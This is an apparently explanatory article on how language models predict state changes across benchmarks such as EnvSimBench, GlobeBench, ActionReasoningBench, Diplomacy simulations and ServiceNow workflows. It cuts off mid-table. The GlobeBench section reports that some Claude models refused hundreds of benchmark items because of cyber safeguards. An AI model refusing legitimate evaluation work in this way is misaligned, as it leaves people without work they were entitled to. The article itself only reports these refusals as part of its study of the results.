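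AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, can notice and repair a mistake, so a single error doesn't always ruin the result. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. At that rate, it would be expected to succeed on 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes the difference to agents that persist in an early mistake, though the longer tasks may also have had harder steps.

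Other data on agents suggest the opposite. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) proposed a constant failure rate for agents on software and research tasks collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Its author, Ord, withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis found that failure rates fell with task length for every model. The earlier essay noted that combining results from people with different constant failure rates makes the decline in success rates slower. The same can happen with tasks of unequal difficulty, so a falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent makes fewer mistakes as it goes on.

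## Simulating text games and software tools

A test can avoid the build-up of errors seen on the grids by giving the model the current state and a single action, then asking for the next state. The model then acts as the environment. This interests AI developers because agents learn by trial and error in practice environments, such as a mock shop or booking system, which take time to build. Using a language model instead would save that time, but the agent would also be trained on the model's mistakes.

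### Sinks, cups and stoves

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on text games about everyday science, such as mixing paint or getting a bath to the right temperature. The dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 steps from 31 games, and GPT-4 attempted 2,954 of them. Each state lists about ten objects with their properties, such as temperature. The prompt gave the state, the action and, in most versions, the rules of the game.

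Wang and colleagues separated the changes an action causes from those the environment makes by itself. If a player turns on a sink with a cup in it, the action turns the sink on and the environment then fills the cup. The environment can also change an object without any action on it. An object on a lit stove gets hotter at every time step, even if the player only looks around. A solver that assumes that whatever the player leaves alone stays the same will get the object's temperature wrong.

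The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when given rules that GPT-4 had written from the games' code. It predicted either the whole next state or only the differences from the current one.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Something changes, whole state | Something changes, differences | Nothing changes, whole state | Nothing changes, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of the action | 76.1% | 75.2% | 73.0% | 89.5% |
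| Changes by the environment | 44.1% | 49.7% | 61.9% | 93.8% |
| Both at once | 59.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 72.2% |

GPT-4 predicted the effects of actions much better than changes made by the environment. On steps where something changes, its best scores across all versions of the prompt were 77.1% for effects of the action, 49.7% for changes by the environment and 59.9% for both at once. When it had to predict both, it left out some environmental changes that it got right when predicting them separately. Many errors involved properties that require arithmetic, such as temperature.

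Four of the researchers also tried the task and got 80% right on a sample where GPT-4 got 49%. The sample came from GPT-4's five worst games, so it doesn't show how large the gap is across all the games.

### What training improved

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the same games to measure how much training helps. They first trained a small version of Qwen (1.5 billion parameters) on 4,237 correct answers from DeepSeek-R1, all for steps where something changes. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. One version rewarded only completely correct answers, while another also gave partial credit, mainly for properties that should change.

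| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After training on R1's answers | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers only | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Then rewarded with partial credit | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 35 to 45 points on steps where nothing changes, but by only 9 or 10 points on steps where something does. The best version nearly matched GPT-4 overall but was 18 points behind on steps with a change. The real gap may be larger, because the GPT-4 figures come from the format that lists differences. With the same rules, GPT-4 got 59.9% of changed states right when it wrote out the whole state.

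The overall scores are also less impressive than they look. Judging from the reported figures, nothing changes in about 59% of the test steps, so a program that always answered "no change" would outscore the model that learned from correct answers only. Over 85% of the available training steps also change nothing. Wu and colleagues left most of these out because including more of them raised accuracy on unchanged states but lowered it on changed ones.

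### 400 calls to software tools

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to software. It tests models on 400 tool calls in 167 simulated environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. The prompt contains the full state, the call and the tool's code. The model predicts the message the tool would return and lists the changes to the state. A program then applies those changes to the old state and checks whether the result exactly matches what the real code produced.

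In 100 of the calls, nothing should change, because the tool either only looks something up or rejects the request. All seven models got 99% or 100% of these right. They did far worse on the 300 calls that change the state, and reasoning mode barely helped most models.

| Model | State-changing calls, direct answer | State-changing calls, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.0% | 24.7% |
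| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 19.0% |

Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The next table gives the percentage of correct states on this set, with the results for 9 to 12 changes averaged.

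| Changes | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.7 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 65 | 81 | 65 | 73 | 71 | 65 | 53 |
| 2 | 37 | 39 | 36 | 38 | 36 | 35 | 22 |
| 3 | 23 | 30 | 24 | 29 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 15 | 18 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
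| 7 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 19 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–12 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The number of changes a call makes is a poor measure of its difficulty. Accuracy falls steeply up to five changes but recovers at seven. The original 400 calls show a similar recovery, which Liu and colleagues traced to repetitive updates. At least one model succeeded on 15 of the 50 calls with seven or more changes, and all 15 followed a simple pattern. For example, blocking a rental property for ten days adds ten records that differ only in their consecutive dates. Other calls overwrite every field of one record with values already in the call.

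### Clock times that no model could know

Some calls were impossible to get right. One verifies a one-time password and should change five values, including the time of verification, but the prompt didn't contain the time at which the real code ran. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five values and got four right, but failed because its time was 34 seconds off. The other six models would have failed even with the right time, since each also missed at least one value that it could have worked out.

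Liu and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 23% to 28% of the failed calls with three or more changes involved a timestamp or another value generated while the code ran, which the model could not have known. GPT-5.4 failed 202 of the 250 calls, and about 57 of those failures involved such a value. Leaving out those 57 calls would raise its score from 19% to 25%, and counting them all as correct would raise it to only 42%. Most of the failures must therefore have another cause.

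They don't explain the low scores at five and six changes either. Even if all 57 calls were among the 100 with five or six changes, GPT-5.4 would have got only five of the other 43 right.

The count is approximate. If nobody could predict these values, every model should fail the same calls. The percentages imply 55 to 58 such failures for five models but only about 47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of the values may have been predictable. The count also leaves out calls with one or two changes, which can have the same problem. In one, a tool marks a task as completed. DeepSeek V3.2 wrongly answered that the task was already complete, although the prompt listed it as in progress. Even without that mistake, it would have had to give the completion time to a hundredth of a second.

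Models also made mistakes unrelated to clocks. In response to a call for an analysis of one company's shares, DeepSeek V3.2 added an invented analysis of Sony. Four models rejected valid wildlife sightings for reasons that, according to Liu and colleagues, don't appear in the code. Models were especially likely to miss new records, such as a log entry that a tool creates alongside its main update. In failed calls that should have added something, they left out the addition 68% to 79% of the time.

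A correct message can hide such errors from an agent. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 got the state wrong on calls with three changes, they still returned the right message in 72% to 86% of cases. Some of these errors, such as a time that is half a minute off, would do little harm in practice, but a missing record could affect every later step.

### A small model that matches GPT-5.4

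Another reason to doubt the scores is that larger models did not do better than smaller ones in two comparisons. Qwen3-4B-Base, the 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained into their own simulator, got 22% of the state-changing calls right before that training, about the same as GPT-5.4. Among the newer Qwen3.5 models, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 15% and the 27-billion-parameter version only 6%. If the test mainly measured the ability to work through program code, larger models should do much better, and reasoning should help.

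Something else probably limits the scores. The benchmark may record changes in ways that a model can't infer from the prompt, or the supplied code may omit rules that affect the result. Training on state-changing calls from other environments raised the small model's score to 31%, higher than the score of any of the seven large models. This would make sense if part of the difficulty is learning the benchmark's conventions, but the model may also have become better at following code. EnvSimBench provides good examples of how models miss changes, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often models would miss them if every answer were predictable.

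### Why "no change" is an easy answer

The near-perfect scores on calls that change nothing are weak evidence of persistence. A model lists only the changes and the program copies everything else, so an empty list is correct for all 100 of these calls, even if the model ignores the state. Liu and colleagues found that many models also returned empty lists for calls that should have made five or more changes.

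GPT-4's results on the text games show how much this copying helps. When the environment made no changes, GPT-4 was right 94% of the time if it listed differences and 62% of the time if it wrote out the whole state. A better test checks which facts stay the same while others change, as Grid-Bench does for cells. Another option is to ask for a value set earlier that the prompt doesn't repeat.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) includes many questions of this second type. Its 1,632 items come from code, business software, games, science and dialogue. The model reads a history of actions and responses, without a snapshot, and predicts the response to one more action. The researchers checked that each correct answer was reproducible, which should exclude arbitrary clock times. A program marks the clear cases and GPT-5.6 Terra judges the rest.

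When the last action changed nothing, the 20 models averaged only 43%, because they still had to work out what the environment would return. The average was 27% when the action changed only things named in the action, and 5% when it also changed things that weren't named.

The 5% figure reflects more than the difficulty of those further changes, because nearly all such items are long artificial audits in which one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. In one audit, a hidden number changes 49 times over 720 turns without appearing in the text. For the first request, GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89, while Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and then applied the remaining rules correctly to that number. Grok's mistake was in tracking state over a long history, as in the handoff logs.

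| Model | All items correct | Refused items | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.6% | 0 | 50% |
| Grok 4.6 | 28.1% | 0 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.4% | 675 | 45% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.0% | 0 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.8% | 0 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.6% | 668 | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.3% | 1,309 | 37% |

Refusals count as failures, and nearly all of them came from Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks. The last column excludes refusals, but the remaining items may be easier or harder than average. Saban and colleagues didn't test Gemini 4.

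Specialised training doesn't guarantee a good score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the next response in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. The model scored 14.5% on GlobeBench, lower than most general-purpose models. A specialised model from Patronus AI, where Saban and colleagues work, came 19th out of 20 with 5.2%.

### Diplomacy and imagined opponents

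In EnvSimBench, the next state depends only on the tool call and the values generated during the run. In many real situations, it also depends on what other people do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets. All orders take effect together, and the rules determine the next board.

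The models had to predict the next board from the current board and either every player's orders or only one player's. They had no map. The table shows exact-match scores on 1,000 boards from human games. The GPT-6 models ran with low reasoning effort.

| Method | Every player's orders | One player's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the old board | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Assume that the given orders succeed | 51.1% | 7.7% |
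| GPT-6 Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 examples | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 320,000 examples | 93.8% | 24.4% |

Copying the old board almost never gives the exact answer, yet it scores 81.5% on a measure that gives credit for each correctly placed unit. When given every player's orders, GPT-6 Sol did worse than a simple program that assumes all orders succeed. Training helped greatly in this case, so a small model can learn to apply the rules to one step. When the model was given only one player's orders, sixteen times as much training data added less than four points. The rules don't determine the other players' orders, so the model has to predict them.

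Mistakes also build up when a model uses its own predictions. With every order known, GPT-6 Sol predicted the fifth board in a series correctly 57.2% of the time when it saw the true fourth board, but 0.2% of the time when it had to work from its own earlier predictions.

Ni and colleagues then used the models to simulate the game for planning. DipNet, a program that imitates human players, chose one player's orders over ten phases from each of 500 starting positions. It succeeded if the player finished with at least as many supply centres, the key territories on the map, as at the start. They then replayed the same orders in the real game engine, where DipNet also controlled the opponents and could respond to the actual board.

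| Model used as the board | Orders the model received | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | one player's | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | one player's | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 examples | one player's | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | every player's | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | every player's | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 examples | every player's | 55.6% | 50.6% |

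When GPT-6 Sol had to simulate the opponents, plans succeeded about twice as often in its simulation as when they were replayed in the game engine. Part of this gap arises because DipNet could react to each new board in the simulation, while the replay used a fixed list of orders. A fairer comparison is with DipNet playing freely in the engine, where it succeeded 65.0% of the time. Compared with that rate, GPT-6 Sol still overestimated success by about 19 percentage points, while GPT-6 Luna did not overestimate it.

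GPT-6 Sol's predictions were no longer too optimistic when it received every player's orders, so the opponents it had simulated were probably too easy to beat. Ni and colleagues found a related problem when an agent used a trained Qwen3-1.7B to choose among possible moves. When the model received every player's orders, choosing among ten options worked nearly as well as it did with the real engine. When the model received only the agent's own orders, considering more options increased the predicted gain but not the real gain.

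## Indirect effects: rules that make one change cause another

The Diplomacy simulations went wrong mainly where the rules left the outcome open because other players could choose their own moves. The rules do determine indirect effects, but no action's description mentions them, so the solver has to derive them. ActionReasoningBench (Handa et al., ICLR 2025) is the most direct test of whether language models can do this.

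### Stable blocks

Suppose again that block A is on B, and that B and C are on the table. Now add a rule that a block is "stable" when it is clear and on the table. Moving A from B to C makes B stable and C unstable, although the arm moved neither of them.

Handa and colleagues group fluents by how they get their values. Actions directly change *basic fluents*, such as "A is on C". *Derived fluents*, such as "C is stable", follow from other fluents through a rule. Some properties never change, such as which places on a map have a road between them. Other rules connect a fluent to itself. For example, a block can't be in two places at once, so when "A is on C" becomes true, "A is on B" becomes false, even if the action's description doesn't say so.

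*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) uses software agents to explain how persistence differs between basic and derived fluents. Whether a tool is registered is a basic fluent, which keeps its value until something changes it. Whether the tool is ready for use is a derived fluent, so its earlier value doesn't justify assuming the same value now. A solver that carries "C is stable" forward from the previous state therefore makes a mistake, even if the guess is often right.

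The rules can also build on each other. In a sample item from their conference slides, Handa and colleagues use a chain of four.

| Property | A block has it when |
|---|---|
| Clear | nothing is on it and the arm isn't holding it |
| Stable | it is clear and on the table |
| Paintable | it is stable and the hand is empty |
| On display | it is paintable and nothing is on it |

In this version of the blocks world, the arm unstacks A from B and then stacks it on C. The next table lists the blocks that have each property.

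| Property | At the start | While the arm holds A | With A on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A, C | B, C | A, B |
| Stable | C | B, C | B |
| Paintable | C | none | B |
| On display | C | none | B |

The description of unstacking A from B states one result, that the arm now holds A. Seven other fluents also change: A is no longer on B, the hand is no longer empty, A is no longer clear, B becomes clear and stable, and C is no longer paintable or on display. Stacking A on C also has one stated result and seven that follow from rules. Between the two actions, C is especially easy to get wrong. Nothing has touched it and it is still stable, but it is no longer paintable because the hand is full.

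The chain of rules is slightly shorter than it looks. A paintable block is stable, a stable block is clear, and a clear block has nothing on it, so every paintable block meets the extra condition for "on display". A solver that works out which blocks are paintable can reuse that answer for which blocks are on display.

### Six kinds of question

The benchmark has 3,498 test questions about sequences of up to 19 actions, plus 149,237 for training. Handa and colleagues sort them into six categories.

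| Category | Example with the three blocks |
|---|---|
| Fluent tracking | Which properties does B have now? |
| State tracking | Which properties hold for all the blocks? |
| Action executability | Which actions are possible now, or which action in this sequence is the first that isn't? |
| Effects of actions | What will be true if the arm unstacks A from B? |
| Numerical | How many blocks are on the table? |
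| Composite | Which properties does B have just before the first impossible action? |

On the questions without the added rules, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o did fairly well at tracking one object, tracking the whole state and predicting effects. They did worse on executability, counting and composite questions. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

Part of the weakness on executability again comes from asking for complete lists, since GPT-4o does much better when it only has to answer true or false. In *ProRAC*, a paper about a method for updating states step by step, Wu and Liu (2025) ran GPT-4o without their method on true-or-false questions from seven of the eight domains. Its average accuracy across the domains was about 84% on fluent tracking, 81% on executability, 78% on effects and 76% on state tracking, so executability was no longer the hardest of the four.

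Counting is hard for a similar reason. To say how many properties of a state are false, a model has to judge every property correctly or make errors that happen to cancel out.

### Facts that never change and facts that are false

Accuracy generally fell as the sequences grew from 1 to 10 and 19 actions. Handa and colleagues found that it fell for indirect effects and for properties that never change, but held steady for direct effects.

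The fall for derived fluents makes sense. Each one depends on many basic facts, so a small decline in tracking those facts can cause a large decline in derived fluents. In a sample item with seven blocks, b1 to b7, whether b7 is on display depends on 14 basic facts: whether each of the six other blocks is on b7, whether b7 is on the table, and whether the arm is holding each of the seven blocks. A solver that gets each fact right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 14 right 87% of the time. At 95% each, it would get all 14 right only 49% of the time.

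The result for properties that never change is more surprising. If two places are connected in the starting description, they are still connected after 19 actions, so a model only has to repeat what it read. No action changes the fact, so the errors can't come from failing to update it. Either the models failed to retain a line near the start of the prompt or they wrongly treated an action as changing it. Both are failures of persistence, like those of the small models that got a person's points wrong when no operation had affected that person.

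Wu and Liu saw the same two kinds of mistake when they read wrong answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Sometimes an action changed the recorded state of an unrelated object, and sometimes it failed to change a related one. They don't report how often each occurred.

On the questions without the added rules, the models were about 12% less accurate when a question concerned false fluents rather than true ones, according to Handa and colleagues. One likely reason is that prompts mostly list what is true and leave the model to infer the rest. The seven-block item describes its starting state with 11 facts, all true. With the basic blocks-world fluents alone, another 53 are false. Adding "stable", "paintable" and "on display" for each block brings the totals to 14 true and 71 false. A complete answer that includes negated properties therefore consists mostly of facts the prompt didn't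 state.

### Seven correct answers out of 38

The best-known result concerns the questions with the added rules. GPT-4o answered none of the open ones correctly, and o1-preview answered 18.4%.

These percentages come from very few questions. The standard error of a percentage depends on the number of questions behind it, so the number can be worked out from the error. If *p* is the share of correct answers, then

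*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) / SE²

o1-preview answered 18.4% of these questions correctly, with a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points. This implies a sample of about 38 questions, seven of them answered correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate on such questions runs from about 9% to 33%.

GPT-4o's score of zero is also uncertain, even though the formula gives a standard error of zero when every answer is wrong. If GPT-4o also answered 38 questions, a true success rate of up to about 9% would be consistent with getting none right. The difference between the two models is probably real. If they answered the same questions, o1-preview got seven right that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o got none right that o1-preview got wrong. Two equally good models would split seven such questions seven to zero, in either direction, about once in 64 trials.

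On true-or-false questions with the added rules, both models scored much higher, partly because guessing gets half of such questions right. Some can also be answered without working out the whole state. In an example Wu and Liu give from the benchmark's ordinary questions, a truck drives from one depot to another, and the solver must judge whether every negated property in a long list holds. The first is that crate0 isn't clear. But crate0 is clear in the starting description, and driving a truck doesn't change that, so the answer is "false" and the solver can ignore the rest of the list. An open question about the same state would require the solver to give every property.

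The higher scores therefore aren't evidence that the models could reliably derive indirect effects. But they do show that GPT-4o's score of zero understates what it could do, because partly correct lists got no credit.

The comparison with ordinary open questions, on which GPT-4o did much better, has further problems. Handa and colleagues had people grade the open answers on indirect effects, while Llama-3.1-70B graded most of the others. If the people graded more strictly, that accounts for part of the drop. The added rules also make answers longer. With seven blocks, they raise the number of fluents from 64 to 85, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The score would probably have fallen somewhat even if the new properties had been basic fluents that the actions changed directly.

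### Did GPT-4o recall the ordinary blocks world?

Handa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o relied on memorized information about the standard domains and so did not account for the rules they had added. This is plausible because the domains come from planning competitions and have been on the internet for years, and because GPT-4 scored far lower on Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld without the familiar names.

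However, in one of its wrong answers, GPT-4o names the added properties but gets "clear" wrong, which doesn't fit this explanation well. A model answering from memory would have no reason to mention properties that the standard domain lacks. It should also have gotten "clear" right, because the usual PDDL version lists the changes to "clear" among the direct effects of every action.

The slides give a different account, based on reading GPT-4o's answers by hand, in which the model considered only the direct effects of the action at each step. The seven-block item illustrates what this would do. It starts with b3 on b7 and b7 on b6. The arm unstacks b3, and the question asks for all the properties of b7, including negated ones. Twelve properties have b7 as their subject, and the only change is that b7 becomes clear. It still isn't on the table, so it isn't stable, paintable or on display.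 A solver that applies only the stated result, "the arm holds b3", gets 11 of the 12 right but misses "clear", so it scores zero under exact match.

This account also fits o1-preview's better score, because deriving four levels of properties after each action takes a lot of writing, and o1-preview reasons at length before it answers. But its training also differs from GPT-4o's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

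The wording of the questions may have caused some errors. The same item describes b3 as "not stacked with any other block" and, a few words later, as sitting on top of b7. Read literally, these descriptions contradict each other. The first is a paraphrase of "b3 is clear", which in this domain means only that nothing is on top of b3. The starting description never uses the word "clear", so the solver has to guess which phrase stands for it, and every property in the chain depends on "clear". A language model probably introduced the paraphrase when it rewrote the questions in more natural English.

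The answer key may also be unreliable. Wu and Liu found several wrong labels in ActionReasoningBench and think the problem may be systematic. They corrected the ones they noticed but didn't have time to check every item. They don't mention the questions with added rules, so those labels may be fine, but with 38 questions, three wrong labels could move a score by eight points.

Fairly simple experiments could separate these explanations. If recall is the problem, replacing every name with a random string should help, or at least do no extra harm, because the model would have no familiar domain to recall. If the model skips derivations, its score should drop with each level of the chain, even for a single action and a question about a single property. Asking about "clear", "stable" and "paintable" separately would measure this directly, without requiring complete lists. Handa and colleagues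 published neither test.

In one example from Wu and Liu, the arm moves a block from the top of another block to the table. The model records that the moved block is clear but not that the block it was on is now clear too. Wu and Liu treat this as a failure on the ramification problem. But many descriptions of the blocks world list that change as a direct effect. If the prompt used one of these, the omission would suggest an error in applying stated effects rather than trouble deriving unstated ones.

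### No scores for newer models

Nobody seems to have published results on the questions with the added rules for any 2025 or 2026 model, including GPT-5, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The evidence on stated rules of this kind therefore comes only from two OpenAI models from 2024, which answered 38 open questions and some true-or-false questions.

Current models would probably do much better. They can write valid Blocksworld plans with hundreds of actions, which they couldn't do if they forgot which blocks had become clear. But "clear" is the first and most familiar link in the chain, and planners can choose moves that keep it easy to track. Good plans are therefore weak evidence that a model would notice that C is no longer paintable.

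Other recent tests include indirect effects but mix them with other difficulties, such as arithmetic in the text games and very long histories in GlobeBench.

### Rules that the agent has to discover

People rarely state the rules behind indirect effects. Someone who asks a phone assistant to change a setting doesn't explain what else the setting affects. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 such requests, all set on an iPhone that Claude Opus 4.5 simulates from a written specification. The model being tested sees the request and the available actions but not the phone's rules. GPT-5.2 checks the result against a list of criteria.

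In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, and listen to a podcast. The agent has to connect the AirPods, turn on mono audio, which sends the full sound to both sides, and centre the balance, which starts far to the right. Under a hidden rule, turning on mono audio pauses the podcast.

GPT-5 passed. It connected the AirPods, switched to mono, centred the balance and pressed play. It is unclear whether it predicted the pause. The phone's message after the switch confirmed only the new mono setting, but the feedback also recorded that playback had stopped, and GPT-5 may have seen that. Its stated reason for pressing play was also unrelated to a pause. It said that everything was ready, so it would start the podcast. A model could reach the right final state this way without predicting the indirect effect.

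The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model met every criterion, for some of the models.

| Model | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5% |

The scores are low partly because of how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios. An AI planner kept making each one harder until a model failed it, and the final set includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail on ordinary requests. More reasoning added only about 1.5 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for other models.

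Many of the scenarios also don't involve indirect effects. For example, an agent can fail by sending a tournament organiser the home addresses of children on a sports team. That is a failure to infer what the user would want, and the agent may have predicted the effects of its action correctly.

The most relevant evidence comes from 156 runs in which models met some criteria but not all. In the earbud scenarios, agents from 11 models turned on mono audio in 89% of runs, but also centred the balance in only 11%. In other scenarios, a user at a theatre rehearsal wants the phone to flash when someone calls, but the phone is in silent mode, where flashing requires a second setting. Agents from five models turned on the flash but not the second setting in 67% of these scenarios, so the phone would not have flashed.

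"Both people hear the podcast equally well" and "the phone flashes for a call" are derived fluents, like "the block is stable", and each depends on more than one setting. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter conclude that agents treat settings as independent of one another. But the agents could have looked up the relevant settings and often didn't, so the failures reflect both not checking the settings and not working out what follows from them. The percentages also cover only runs that contained an error, so they are higher than the rates across all runs.

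### Hidden workflows in office software

Business software has many rules that users never see. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and IT problems. The test version has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are automatic procedures that start when certain data change. The agent gets 108 tools for reading and changing records, but no description of the workflows.

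Two of the workflows can trigger each other. One lowers a user's security clearance by a level when the user has more than three assets, such as laptops. When a user's clearance changes, the other removes any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user now has. Suppose a user has clearance level 2 and three assets, one of which requires level 2.

| Event | Result | Does the tool's reply mention it? |
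|---|---|---|
| The agent assigns a fourth asset, which requires level 1 | The user has four assets | yes |
| The first workflow starts | The user's clearance drops to level 1 | no |
| The second workflow starts | The user loses the asset that requires level 2 | no |

The agent asked for one more asset and received a success message, but the user still has three. If the agent next assigns another level-2 asset, it breaks the rule against giving anyone an asset above their clearance, although the same assignment would have been allowed a moment earlier.

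Agents had to complete 50 such tasks, which took 13 actions on average, without breaking constraints like this one. In one version they saw only the tools' replies, and in the other they also saw a log of every change to the database after each action. The table shows how many tasks each model completed, and how many of those it completed without a violation.

| Model | Completed, replies only | Without a violation | Completed, with log | Without a violation |
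|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 2 | 29 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 | 4 | 18 | 7 |

When agents saw only the replies, most of the tasks they completed involved a violation. The log helped every model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of all, but the best result was still only 15 completions without a violation out of 50. The log shows an indirect effect only after it has happened, so an agent that reads it doesn't have to derive that effect but still has to keep track of the current state of the users and assets. Gupta and colleagues found that agents often failed to do this and generally didn't try to undo violations. Some tasks were impossible to complete without breaking a constraint. The prompt asked agents to report these tasks, but none of the models identified them correctly.

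In a simpler exercise, the models had to identify which constraint a finished sequence of actions had broken and which action was responsible. GPT-5.1 was right in 4% of cases with the tools' replies and 42% with the log. When only one constraint was involved, seeing the changes in the log raised the accuracy of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10% or 20% to 80% each. Cases with several violations were harder, but their logs were also about twice as long, at 109,000 tokens on average.

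Gupta and colleagues also tested prediction directly. A model was given up to five actions and had to list every resulting change in the database. The overlap between predicted and actual changes averaged 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For sequences of a single action, none of the three produced a completely correct list. The correct lists can be very long. In one example from the paper, updating a single IT incident led to 88 recorded changes, most of them in new entries that track response times and other statistics.

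These results can't prove the paper's claim that language models don't simulate the world, because the prompt described the tables and tools and gave some examples, but left out the rules. A model couldn't know that updating an incident adds a row to a particular statistics table unless it already knew ServiceNow well or could infer this from the examples. With "stable" blocks, by contrast, the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. A fair test of whether models can derive indirect effects in office software would give them the two clearance workflows in writing and ask what happens after the fourth asset.

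As with the iPhone scenarios, the newest models Gupta and colleagues tested date from late 2025, so the results don't cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The agents also had little chance to learn the rules by experiment, because their instructions set the order of steps. Gupta and colleagues suggest letting agents try harmless actions first to find out which workflows those actions trigger. For instance, an agent could assign a spare asset to a test account and check the account's clearance before and after.

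## Writing the state down or handing it to a program

Agents in the office-software test completed more tasks without breaking a rule when they could read a log of every change. Most of the other tests described so far gave the model no tools and no record of the state except what it wrote itself. In practice, developers can supply both. The table shows four ways to do this and how each divides the work.

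| Method | What the language model does | What a program does |
|---|---|---|
| State rewritten after every action (ProRAC) | Reads the starting state, applies each action, answers the question | Passes each state on to the next call |
| Separate record of a long conversation (StateMem) | Records facts, notices replacements, works out new values | Flags facts that depend on a replaced one |
| Formal rules for a solver | Writes the rules, the starting state and the goal | Finds a plan and computes every state along it |
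| Live tools | Chooses actions and decides when to check the state | Carries out each action and reports the state |

### One call for each action

Writing out intermediate states already lets a model get around the limits of a single pass. ProRAC, the method that Wu and Liu proposed in November 2025, goes further and gives each action its own call to the model. It has three steps:

1. The model reads the problem and separates the initial state, the list of actions and the question.
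2. For each action, a new call supplies the current state, the action and a hand-written English description of the rules. The model checks whether the action is possible and then returns the new state of every object.
3. The model compares the question with the final state.

Suppose A is on B, and B and C are on the table. The arm moves A onto C and then B onto A, and the question is whether C is clear.

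| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the text | on B, clear | on the table, not clear | on the table, clear |
| After the first call | on C, clear | on the table, clear | on the table, not clear |
| After the second call | on C, not clear | on A, clear | on the table, not clear |

The second call contains the middle row but not the first move. ProRAC therefore turns a state-tracking problem into a series of questions about single actions, each asked with a snapshot of the current state.

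Wu and Liu tested the method on ActionReasoningBench, ACPBench and TRAC, a Blocksworld test with at most five actions per question. The table shows their scores averaged over domains and tasks, using only the yes-or-no questions for ACPBench. In the "steps in one answer" column, the model saw two examples solved with a similar procedure but had to carry out the whole procedure in a single answer.

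| Benchmark | Model | Direct answer | Steps in one answer | ProRAC |
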